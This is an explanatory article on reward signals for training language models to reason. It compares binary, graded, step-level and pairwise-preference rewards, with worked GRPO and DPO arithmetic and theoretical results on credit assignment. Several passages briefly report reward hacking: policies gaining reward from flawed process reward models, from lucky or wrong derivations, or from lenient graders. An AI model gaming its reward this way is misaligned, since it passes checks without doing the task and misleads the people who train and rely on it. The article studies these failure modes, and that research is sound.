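# Partial credit, step-level rewards and the limits of pairwise preferences in training models to reason

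## Scores, step scores and comparisons as training signals

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text. In post-training, the model then attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters based on judgments of those attempts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two responses they prefer. RLHF became the usual way to make models follow instructions and behave safely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running tests on a program. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, credit RLVR with the greatest advances in reasoning.

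Automatic checks usually mark an attempt only as right or wrong. That suits a short problem with one definite answer, but a proof of several pages can be nearly right and still get the same result as a blank page. Researchers have tried finer signals: a score for the whole attempt, a score for each step, or a ranking of attempts against each other. They disagree about which of these a model needs in order to learn long reasoning.

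### One problem and four attempts

Examiners in mathematics competitions grade nearly correct proofs with a marking scheme, or rubric, which lists checkpoints and deductions with points attached. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used such schemes in *QED-Nano* to train a small model to write olympiad proofs. One scheme, for a problem about a sequence, divides 7 points among three checkpoints: 1 for an inequality, 4 for proving that the sequence is bounded, and 2 for proving that it is periodic.

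This example uses four hypothetical attempts at the problem. Attempt A proves everything and scores 7. Attempt B reaches the first two checkpoints but fails on periodicity, and scores 5. Attempt C proves only the inequality and scores 1. Attempt D goes wrong at once and scores 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, each attempt has three steps, one per checkpoint.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The policy produces a *rollout*, meaning one complete attempt at a problem. A grader returns a number, the *reward*, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that well-rewarded text becomes more probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives the general shape of the update:

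$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ for everything before it. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make $a_t$ more probable. The weight $\Psi_t$ sets how far they move, and a negative weight reverses the direction.

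The raw reward could serve as the weight, but then C would get a push upward for its single point. Most algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward they expected. What remains is the *advantage*: how much better the attempt did than expected. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and uses the group's own average:

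$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The numerator is the reward of rollout $i$ minus the group mean, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can move the policy.

Suppose the four attempts form one group. A *binary reward* gives 1 to a fully correct attempt and 0 to any other. A *graded reward*, or *partial credit*, gives a partly correct attempt a number between 0 and 1.

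| Attempt | Graded reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +1.31 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 5 | +0.61 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 1 | −0.79 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.14 | 0 | −0.58 |

Partial credit makes B's text more probable, while the binary reward makes it less probable and penalizes B exactly as much as D. Dividing all the marks by 7 would change nothing, because GRPO divides by the spread of the marks.

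Graded and binary rewards are both *outcome rewards*, which give one number to a whole attempt. In the GRPO formula, the advantage does not depend on the token index $t$, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Graded rewards therefore give B's failed periodicity argument an advantage of +0.61, and binary rewards give its sound proof of boundedness −0.58. Working out which steps caused a success or failure is called *credit assignment*. Outcome rewards rely on averaging over many rollouts to do this.

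A *process reward* scores each step separately, usually with a *process reward model* (PRM), a second model trained to score steps. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards. It normalizes all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later one. Suppose the PRM gives 1 to a step that earns its checkpoint and 0 to any other step. Six of the twelve steps in the example earn theirs, so the mean and the standard deviation are both ½ and the normalized scores are +1 and −1. B's three steps then get advantages of +1, 0 and −1, and the failed step becomes less probable. C's steps get −1, −2 and −1. Its first step, the inequality, gets −1 despite being correct because the two steps after it failed.

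To get labels for training a PRM, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, but chose to use them only up to the first mistake in each solution. Compared with a binary verdict, these labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution, which is the third step in B and the first in D. They add nothing for a correct solution, because the verdict already means that every step is right.

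In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labelers with sampling. A model writes several continuations from a given step to the end of the solution, eight in their experiments, and the step's score is the share that reach the correct answer. But they trained their PRM on a cruder label, 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, because it fitted standard training code.

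### Learning from comparisons

A *pairwise preference* is a label stating which of two responses to the same prompt is better, without stating by how much. To turn such labels into something an algorithm can maximize, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and lets the chance of preferring one response rise with the difference between the scores:

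$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the hidden scores equaled the olympiad marks, a judge would prefer C to D 73% of the time, A to B 88% and B to C 98%. Under this model, the size of the gap between two scores shows only in how often judges agree. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities.

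In RLHF, a reward model learns these scores from pairs of responses. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one, so the reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. It then scores new rollouts, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised, does away with the separate reward model. They began from the usual goal of RLHF: a high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reward function, the best policy under that goal has an exact formula. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on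 the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, where only differences count, and leaves a loss that involves nothing but the policy and its reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus the reference policy's, $\Delta_l$ is the corresponding difference for the rejected response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, and it pushes harder when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected response higher.

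On the pair "A over B", DPO has the same problem as the binary reward. It pushes down the probability of all of B, including the two steps that earned 5 points, except where A and B open with identical text and the upward push on A cancels the downward push on B. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports that the inventors of a variant called Step-DPO attributed DPO's weak results on long chains of reasoning to this problem. Step-DPO keeps the correct opening fixed and compares only the next step, with a correct step preferred over the first incorrect one.

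Later methods build such step pairs automatically. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) samples two candidate steps after the same opening and uses eight continuations to estimate how likely each is to lead to a correct answer. It keeps the pair only if one candidate is about one and a half times as likely to succeed as the other. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model as its own judge. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs, and the candidates with the most and the fewest wins become the training pair.

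### What is judged, and in what form

Training signals differ in two independent ways that discussions often conflate: whether the judge looks at the whole attempt or each step, and whether the judgment is right or wrong, a number, or a comparison. A comparison gives only an order (*ordinal* information), while a number also gives the size of the differences (*cardinal* information). Researchers have used all six combinations. Code is the standard case of a right-or-wrong judgment of a whole attempt. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a binary reward that gives a program 1 only if it passes every test.

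| What is judged | Form | Example | Result for the four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt | Right or wrong | A program passes all its tests or fails (Li and colleagues) | A 1; B, C and D 0 |
| Whole attempt | Number | A proof gets a mark out of 7 (Qu and colleagues) | A 7, B 5, C 1, D 0 |
| Whole attempt | Comparison | A person picks the better of two responses (Rafailov and colleagues) | A over B, B over C, C over D, and the three pairs that follow from these |
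| Each step | Right or wrong | People label steps up to the first mistake (Lightman and colleagues) | A: right, right, right. B: right, right, wrong. C: right, wrong. D: wrong |
| Each step | Number | Share of continuations that reach the right answer (Wang and colleagues) | For B, perhaps 6 in 8 after the second step and 1 in 8 after the third |
| Each step | Comparison | A model compares candidate next steps (Zhang and colleagues) | After two sound steps, A's periodicity argument over B's |

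Partial credit and process rewards are different training signals, although both look like finer feedback. The grader in *QED-Nano* works through the checkpoints one by one, but GRPO receives only the total score, and Qu and colleagues state that they used no process rewards. A process reward scores each step, but that score can be as coarse as right or wrong.

A signal's form can also change between the judgment and the policy update. A reward model turns comparisons into numbers, while Xiong and colleagues turn estimated success rates into comparisons and drop the numbers. People who rate responses from 1 to 5 supply cardinal information, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The table therefore sorts signals by the form of the original judgment, regardless of the form used to update the policy.

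### The thesis

In these terms, a common argument about training models to reason has three premises:

1. On long tasks a policy needs finer signals than a right-or-wrong verdict on the whole attempt.
2. Those signals should reach the individual steps.
3. Pairwise preferences cannot supply them.

Xiong and colleagues argue for the first two premises together. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any reward, and when Xiong and colleagues located the first error by hand in 100 failed attempts, its position varied widely. For the third premise, Zhao and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free preferences can leave a policy far from the best one available. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, says more cautiously that DPO on whole responses may be insufficient because it overlooks the credit due to individual steps.

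The two premises are independent, and Qu and colleagues act on only the first. Li and colleagues tested the first in programming, using the share of tests passed as partial credit, and found no reliable gain over the binary reward. *VeriGate* (2026) challenges the second premise on the grounds that a PRM is itself a trained model. It can be biased, and it invites *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains reward without serving the purpose the reward was meant to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes process rewards as denser than outcome rewards but harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to hack.

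The third premise is the least settled, because some of the people who accept the first two train on comparisons. Xiong and colleagues do so, and Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that a model judges long solutions more consistently when it compares them than when it scores them. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues concerns a labeler who compares complete responses. A comparison of steps, such as ranking A's periodicity argument above B's, does locate the mistake, but it doesn't record that the mistake lost 2 points rather than 6.

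## Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches little on long tasks

When a model is rewarded only for whether its answer is right or wrong, the reward on a long task is almost always 0. A reward of 1 applies equally to every step, and a wrong derivation can earn it by happening to end in the right answer. How serious these problems are depends largely on how often the model already succeeds.

### Success becomes rare

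Suppose an attempt has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and one failed step ruins the whole. The attempt then succeeds with probability $p^n$. If GRPO samples $G$ rollouts for the problem, all of them fail with probability $(1-p^n)^G$. With $p = 0.9$ and groups of 16, the numbers are:

| Steps | Chance that one rollout succeeds | Share of groups with no success |
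|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 13% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.96% |

The policy learns nothing from a group with no success. Every reward equals the group mean of 0, so the numerator of every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Each token's gradient then gets a weight of zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spectral Policy Optimization* that such groups are common early in training, when the model is still weak. In the olympiad example, attempts B, C and D would form such a group if A were missing. Their marks of 5, 1 and 0 differ, so a graded reward would still produce an update.

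A single success is enough to restart learning. In a group of 16, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. The formula $p^n$ also underestimates the success rate, because models can notice and repair their own mistakes. And $p$ rises during training. On a 50-step task, raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the share of groups with no success from 92% to 28%.

### One verdict for every step

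With $p = 0.9$ and 20 steps, a failed attempt contains almost 18 sound steps on average, and GRPO makes all of them less probable. Such near misses occur in practice. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) examined 50 of a language model's solutions to grade-school math problems, and 16% of them scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for step quality but reached a wrong answer.

Averaging over many rollouts corrects the direction of these updates. A sound first step raises the chance of finishing all 20 steps from 12.2% to 13.5%, while a faulty one lowers it to zero. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the sound step therefore gets an average advantage of about +0.014 and the faulty step −0.12, so both signs are right. In any single rollout, though, the sound step gets either +0.88 or −0.12. Its average advantage is small compared with this noise, so the policy needs many rollouts to learn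 from it. With 50 steps, that average shrinks to about +0.0006.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also provides direct evidence that a model can learn about steps from outcomes. Models learned to judge other systems' work and were rewarded only for the final judgment, but they still got better at locating the first wrong step. On records of AI agents carrying out tasks, their accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The gains in mathematics were larger, probably because checking a final answer there usually means checking each line, whereas an agent may fail because of something it never did. Because these models judged solutions rather than writing them, the result supports outcome rewards only indirectly.

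### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer gives full reward to a flawed or even degenerate derivation that happens to end correctly. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) treats this as the counterpart of the near miss, where a derivation that fails at the last step gets no reward.

Longer tasks make the problem worse because fewer attempts succeed genuinely, so lucky ones make up a larger share of those rewarded. Suppose 1% of failed attempts reach the right answer by luck. With $p = 0.9$, lucky attempts then make up 7% of the rewarded ones at 20 steps and 66% at 50 steps. The 1% is an assumption, and the rate would be much higher for a multiple-choice question and much lower for a question whose answer is a twelve-digit number.

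A model can't guess the answer to a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion. The risk is instead that the grader makes a mistake. Tu and colleagues used a language model to rate the quality of reasoning from 1 to 5. When they trained a policy with a reward that gave credit for these ratings even if the proof was wrong, 34.2% of the incorrect responses got a 3 or more. A finer reward can therefore also create false positives.

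A reward for the final answer also doesn't specify how to reach it. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which a model sees two chains of linked points and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. They proved that a model can earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth along the chain for an arbitrarily long time. But they also proved that training on the final answer alone can lead a small model to walk straight down the chain, one point at a time.

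### Recovering step rewards from totals

All this suggests that outcome labels are much poorer data than step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions they are not. Their learner has a fixed collection of attempts, each with a single number: the sum of the rewards for its steps. It looks for a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and run any algorithm designed for process rewards. When the learner uses the recovered rewards to estimate how well a policy would do, its error is at most about

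$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of attempts in the collection, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate rules and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

The remaining term, $C$, measures *coverage*. For each situation and action, we divide how often the policy of interest reaches that situation and takes that action by how often the policy that produced the data does. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If the policy of interest takes some action in some situation ten times as often as the policy that produced the data, $C$ is at least 10. Earlier analyses of learning from totals used ratios between the probabilities of whole attempts, which can be exponentially larger.

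Surprisingly, totals are enough, even though a rule could be too generous to early steps and too strict on later ones, with the errors cancelling in the sum. The proof relies on many attempts reaching the same situation by different routes and leaving it by different routes. If the rule's error varied a lot between the routes in, the errors on the routes out could not cancel it for every attempt, and the mismatch would show up in the totals.

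A result that holds "up to polynomial factors" can still leave a large difference in how much data is needed. For a fixed error, the formula above requires data in proportion to $H^3$, so a task ten times as long needs a thousand times as many attempts. That is only an upper limit, and step labels also become less efficient on longer tasks. Ren and Xie (2026) quantify the difference in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. In their setting, learning from total rewards requires attempts in proportion to $H^4$, compared with $H^3$ for learning from step rewards. On a task of 100 steps, the extra factor of $H$ means roughly a hundred times as much data.

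Coverage is the bigger difficulty for language models. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, but a language model's situation is everything it has written so far, so two different texts never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage then essentially reduces to the ratio for whole attempts. If the data come from a policy that succeeds with probability $p^n$ and the goal is a policy that always succeeds, $C$ must be at least $1/p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, that is 194 at 50 steps and about 38,000 at 100. The theorem still holds, but $C$ is very large for long texts because success is so rare. Step labels don't remove this obstacle in a fixed collection of attempts, since they can't supply the missing successful attempts.

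### How the evidence about an early step fades

Emadi asked how many final verdicts it takes to tell whether one particular step was good or bad. The analysis follows the meaning of an attempt rather than its exact words, and makes four assumptions:

- The policy stays fixed.
- What happens next depends only on the current state of the argument.
- The final verdict is binary.
- Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so that at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of the statistical difference survives it.

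If the difference right after step $t$ is $\Delta^2$, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ of it is left in the verdict. The number of verdicts needed to detect it is at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Turned around, the formula gives a *critical horizon* of about $\ln(n\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$ steps before the end, beyond which $n$ verdicts cannot settle the question. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million verdicts, the horizon is about 110 steps. With $\eta = 0.7$ it is 32. Doubling the number of verdicts adds fewer than seven steps even in the first case.

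In an all-or-nothing proof, this decay is the same as that of $p^n$. A sound partial proof stays sound at the next step with probability 0.9 and a broken one stays broken, so $\eta$ is at most 0.9 by Emadi's rule for overlapping futures. Evidence also fades when later steps repair an early mistake, but then the mistake hardly affects success, so there is less need to find it. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay on artificial chains with a known $\eta$ but left estimating $\eta$ from data to future work, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate the critical horizon of a real reasoning model.

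The result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Their equivalence is useful only when a ratio they call coverage stays moderate, and Emadi notes that coverage grows exponentially with the number of steps in this setting. Emadi's bound also applies to a learner that sees only final verdicts, while Jia and colleagues' learner also compares attempts that pass through the same situation. Finally, a binary verdict on a chain of steps is the product of the step scores rather than their sum, because a single 0 makes the whole 0.

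Ren and Xie prove that when an attempt counts only if every step succeeds, a learner with outcome labels may need a number of attempts proportional to $2^H$, even if coverage in Jia and colleagues' sense is no worse than 2. This is because almost every label is an uninformative 0. At 20 steps, $2^H$ is about a million. For sums, however, outcome labels increase the number of attempts needed by only the extra factor of $H$. This supports partial credit as much as step rewards, since a total of marks is a sum.

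Outcome feedback can teach less than step feedback even on short tasks. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect new attempts as they go. They found the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent under a coverage condition, but they also constructed two-step problems in which the learner needs exponentially more attempts without step feedback. In these problems, the number of attempts grows with the number of features that determine the reward.

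### What the policy can already do

When a model generates its own attempts, step feedback can help it reach successes it would otherwise never sample, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved this for a simplified language model that trains only its last layer and has one correct response per prompt. If the model starts with probability $\alpha$ of giving that response, the number of reward checks it needs grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If it starts no better than choosing tokens at random, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Checking after every token whether the response is still correct reduces this to linear growth. This result assumes that the checker is never wrong about a partial answer, which is hard to achieve with a trained step scorer.

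Two other theoretical papers give similar results on the role of the starting model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that with outcome rewards alone, the number of reward checks must grow in proportion to coverage at the level of whole responses. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) gives a method whose number of rollouts per prompt grows only slightly faster than this coverage.

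Experiments show the same dependence on the starting success rate. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that produced the desired behavior about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. A group of 16 attempts would contain no success 57% of the time at the first rate and 92% of the time at the second. Because the models also differed in size, the starting rate may not explain the whole difference. On a mathematical task in the same paper, a model that started at 3.9% stalled near 10%, while a version first trained on the correct derivation started at 26.6% and reached 85.9%. A starting rate of 3 to 4% was enough for one task but not the other, which suggests that there is no universal threshold.

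### Ways to keep the binary reward

If the trouble is that successes are rare, one can make them less rare and leave the reward alone.

The easiest way to get a useful signal from a right-or-wrong reward is to choose problems of suitable difficulty. When a policy solves a problem between 20% and 80% of the time, at least 97% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that easy problems can be essential for a small model learning to follow chains. If enough of the training puzzles started near the end of a chain, the model learned in a reasonable time and could also handle longer chains. Without such puzzles, it barely changed even after exponentially long training. Short proofs may not prepare a model for long ones in the same way, because a long proof may need an idea that no short proof contains, while following a longer chain only repeats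 the same operation.

The evidence for filtering is weaker on real problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples other problems instead, among other changes. Tu and colleagues compared DAPO with GRPO on HiMath, their collection of 151 mathematics problems, and DAPO scored 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points higher on three models. They trained on 105 of the problems, leaving 46 for testing, so the advantage is about one problem.

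Sampling more rollouts works when success is only moderately rare. At 50 steps and $p = 0.9$, about 400 rollouts per problem would bring the share of groups with no success back down to 13%. At 100 steps, it would take about 78,000. Emadi adds that rollouts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. On grade-school math, the correlation was about 0.49, so however many rollouts were drawn, they were worth no more than about two independent ones for estimating the success rate. A large batch of independent samples can still contain a first success.

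Making the samples more varied has had mixed results. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports the share of problems that models solved at least once in 256 tries. Adding instructions to the prompt raised this share from 51.2% to 54.4% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for a model with 4 billion. More than a fifth of the larger model's answers were already running past the length limit, so a lack of variety was probably not what held it back.

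A more direct remedy is to give the policy part of the solution. Giving it the first 30 of 50 steps leaves only 20 to complete, which reduces the share of groups with no success from 92% to 13%. Each HiMath problem has three linked sub-questions. Tu and colleagues trained the policy on the third, with solutions to the first two in the prompt, and removed these hints for testing. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 30.4% to 39.1% after training with hints written by another model, and to 45.6% with human-written hints.

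A second 7-billion-parameter model allows a closer comparison:

| Training method | HiMath | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 19.6% | 77.8% |
| Imitating solutions, with human-written hints | 32.6% | 77.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with model-written hints | 34.8% | 84.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with human-written hints | 41.3% | 84.8% |

Imitation accounts for more than half of the gain on HiMath but none of the gain on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, so reinforcement learning with hints seems to have taught the model something more general than the solutions it saw. The comparison isn't a clean test of the binary reward, because Tu and colleagues gave wrong answers 0 but correct answers between 0.6 and 1, depending on the judge's rating of the reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those ratings rather than from the hints.

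## What a step-level reward measures

Researchers use "process reward" for three quantities: whether a step is correct, how likely the attempt is to succeed from there, and how much the step changed that likelihood. These can differ for the same step, because a correct step may not bring the solution any closer, and a wrong step may do little harm if the model later corrects it.

### Correctness, success probability and progress

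Let $x$ be a problem and $y_1, \dots, y_t$ the first $t$ steps of an attempt. *Correctness* is a yes-or-no property of a single step:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t \text{ is correct, given } x \text{ and the earlier steps} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A PRM for correctness estimates the probability that $c_t = 1$. *Success probability* concerns only the final result:

$$q_t^\mu = P_\mu(R = 1 \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

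Here $R$ is the binary reward and $\mu$ is the policy that writes the remaining steps. *Progress* is the change that one step makes to this probability:

$$a_t^\mu = q_t^\mu - q_{t-1}^\mu$$

Progress is the advantage of a single step. The success probability of a finished attempt is either 1 or 0, so the progress of all its steps adds up to $R - q_0^\mu$.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses the equations $4x + 3y = 25$ and $7x + 6y = 49$ as an example. The solution is $x = 1$, $y = 7$. The table gives hypothetical success probabilities for a policy that solves the problem 60% of the time.

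| Step | Correct? | Success probability | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the two equations | Yes | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0 |
| Double the first equation and subtract the second | Yes | 0.60 → 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Conclude that $10x + 9y = 25$ | No | 0.60 → 0.20 | −0.40 |
| After that mistake, withdraw it and start again | Yes | 0.20 → 0.60 | +0.40 |
| After that mistake, subtract the second equation to get $3x + 3y = -24$ | Unclear | 0.20 → 0.10 | −0.10 |

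Restating the equations is correct but makes no progress. The mistake and its repair cancel out, so rewarding progress gives a policy no reason to make mistakes just to repair them. The algebra in the last row is valid but starts from a false equation. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define correctness only up to the first error because the meaning of "correct" becomes ambiguous after that.

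Success probability has a different weakness, which is that it gives a step credit for the work of earlier steps. In another example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in a different attempt raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks partial solutions by success probability places the first attempt higher, even though its latest step did harm. That attempt is still slightly more likely to succeed, so Setlur and colleagues combine success probability with progress. They reject correctness as the target because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. That argument suits problems with a checkable answer better than proofs, where every line has to be correct.

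### Which policy finishes the attempt

Success probability and progress both depend on the policy that writes the remaining steps. The obvious choice is the policy in training, $\pi$, but Setlur and colleagues show that its own progress adds nothing to an outcome reward on average. Their combined reward for a step is $q_t^\pi + \alpha\, a_t^\mu$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. If $\mu$ is the same policy as $\pi$, this becomes

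$$q_t^\pi + \alpha\,(q_t^\pi - q_{t-1}^\pi) = (1+\alpha)\, q_t^\pi - \alpha\, q_{t-1}^\pi$$

The last term doesn't depend on which step the policy takes next, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the average update. The average update is therefore the one from outcome rewards, multiplied by $1 + \alpha$. Measuring the policy's own progress can still make updates less noisy, which matters on long tasks, but it can't change their average direction.

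Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a separate policy, the *prover*. A very strong prover is a poor choice because it almost always succeeds, even after a useless or wrong step, and a very weak one is a poor choice because it almost always fails, even after a good step. Suppose a step raises the policy's success probability from 0.1 to 0.2. If the prover samples four solutions from the policy and succeeds when any of them is correct, its success probability rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's progress grows from 0.10 to 0.25. With 32 solutions, the prover's success probability rises only from 0.97 to 0.999, and progress shrinks to 0.03.

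They also prove that, for a small update of an idealized kind, the policy's improvement is at least proportional to

$$\operatorname{Var}_\pi[a^\mu] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[a^\mu a^\pi]$$

The first term is large when the prover's progress differs a lot between the steps that the policy might take. The second is large when the same steps help both the prover and the policy. A prover weaker than the policy can make both terms large, so the policy isn't simply learning to imitate a better model.

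### Where the labels come from

People usually label steps for correctness. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. A true statement that leads to a dead end can therefore count as a mistake. They labeled every step before the mistake correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect, even if a later step repaired the mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake.

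Lightman and colleagues' labels also contained some information about progress. Their instructions reserved "positive" for correct steps that moved toward the solution, and used "neutral" for correct, easily checked steps that did not. In an early phase, labelers rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. But the PRM worked best when Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, which removes the distinction between correct steps that make progress and those that don't.

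Human labels are expensive and imperfect. Even on grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labels because annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues required labelers to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test.

*Math-Shepherd* samples continuations to estimate the probability $q$ of success after a step. If $K$ of $N$ continuations succeed, the estimate is $K/N$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. Suppose that 6 of 8 continuations succeed after the second step of attempt B, the olympiad proof that fails on periodicity, and 1 of 8 after the third. The estimates are 0.75 ± 0.15 and 0.13 ± 0.12, so the third step's progress is −0.63 ± 0.19. Eight continuations are enough to identify a step this bad, but far too few to detect one that raises the chance of success from 0.5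 to 0.6, because the standard error of that difference is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 200 continuations before the step and 200 after it.

The cruder label, 1 if any of the eight continuations succeeds, is even less informative. The false equation in the table leaves each continuation a 20% chance of success, so in 83% of cases its label would be 1. That label is a reasonable measure of whether the model can still recover, but not of whether the step is correct.

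*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM to output a success probability and a measure of how reliable that estimate is. Training fits the PRM to the number of successes among 16 continuations instead of treating the observed share as the exact success probability. The PRM outputs a mean $m$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which describe a range of plausible success probabilities with standard deviation $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)}$. A score of 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 0.15 if $\kappa$ is 7 and about 0.04 if $\kappa$ is 99.

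*Implicit process rewards* need only verdicts on whole attempts. They reuse the formula behind DPO, with a second language model $\pi_\phi$ as the scorer:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Training raises $r(y)$ for correct attempts and lowers it for incorrect ones. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the score splits into one term per step. The running total up to a step estimates future success, as Gadetsky and colleagues explain in their review of these methods, and each step's term corresponds to progress. The training data constrain only the totals, so the split between steps relies on patterns across many attempts. Because new verdicts are easy to obtain, developers can keep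 retraining the scorer as the policy changes.
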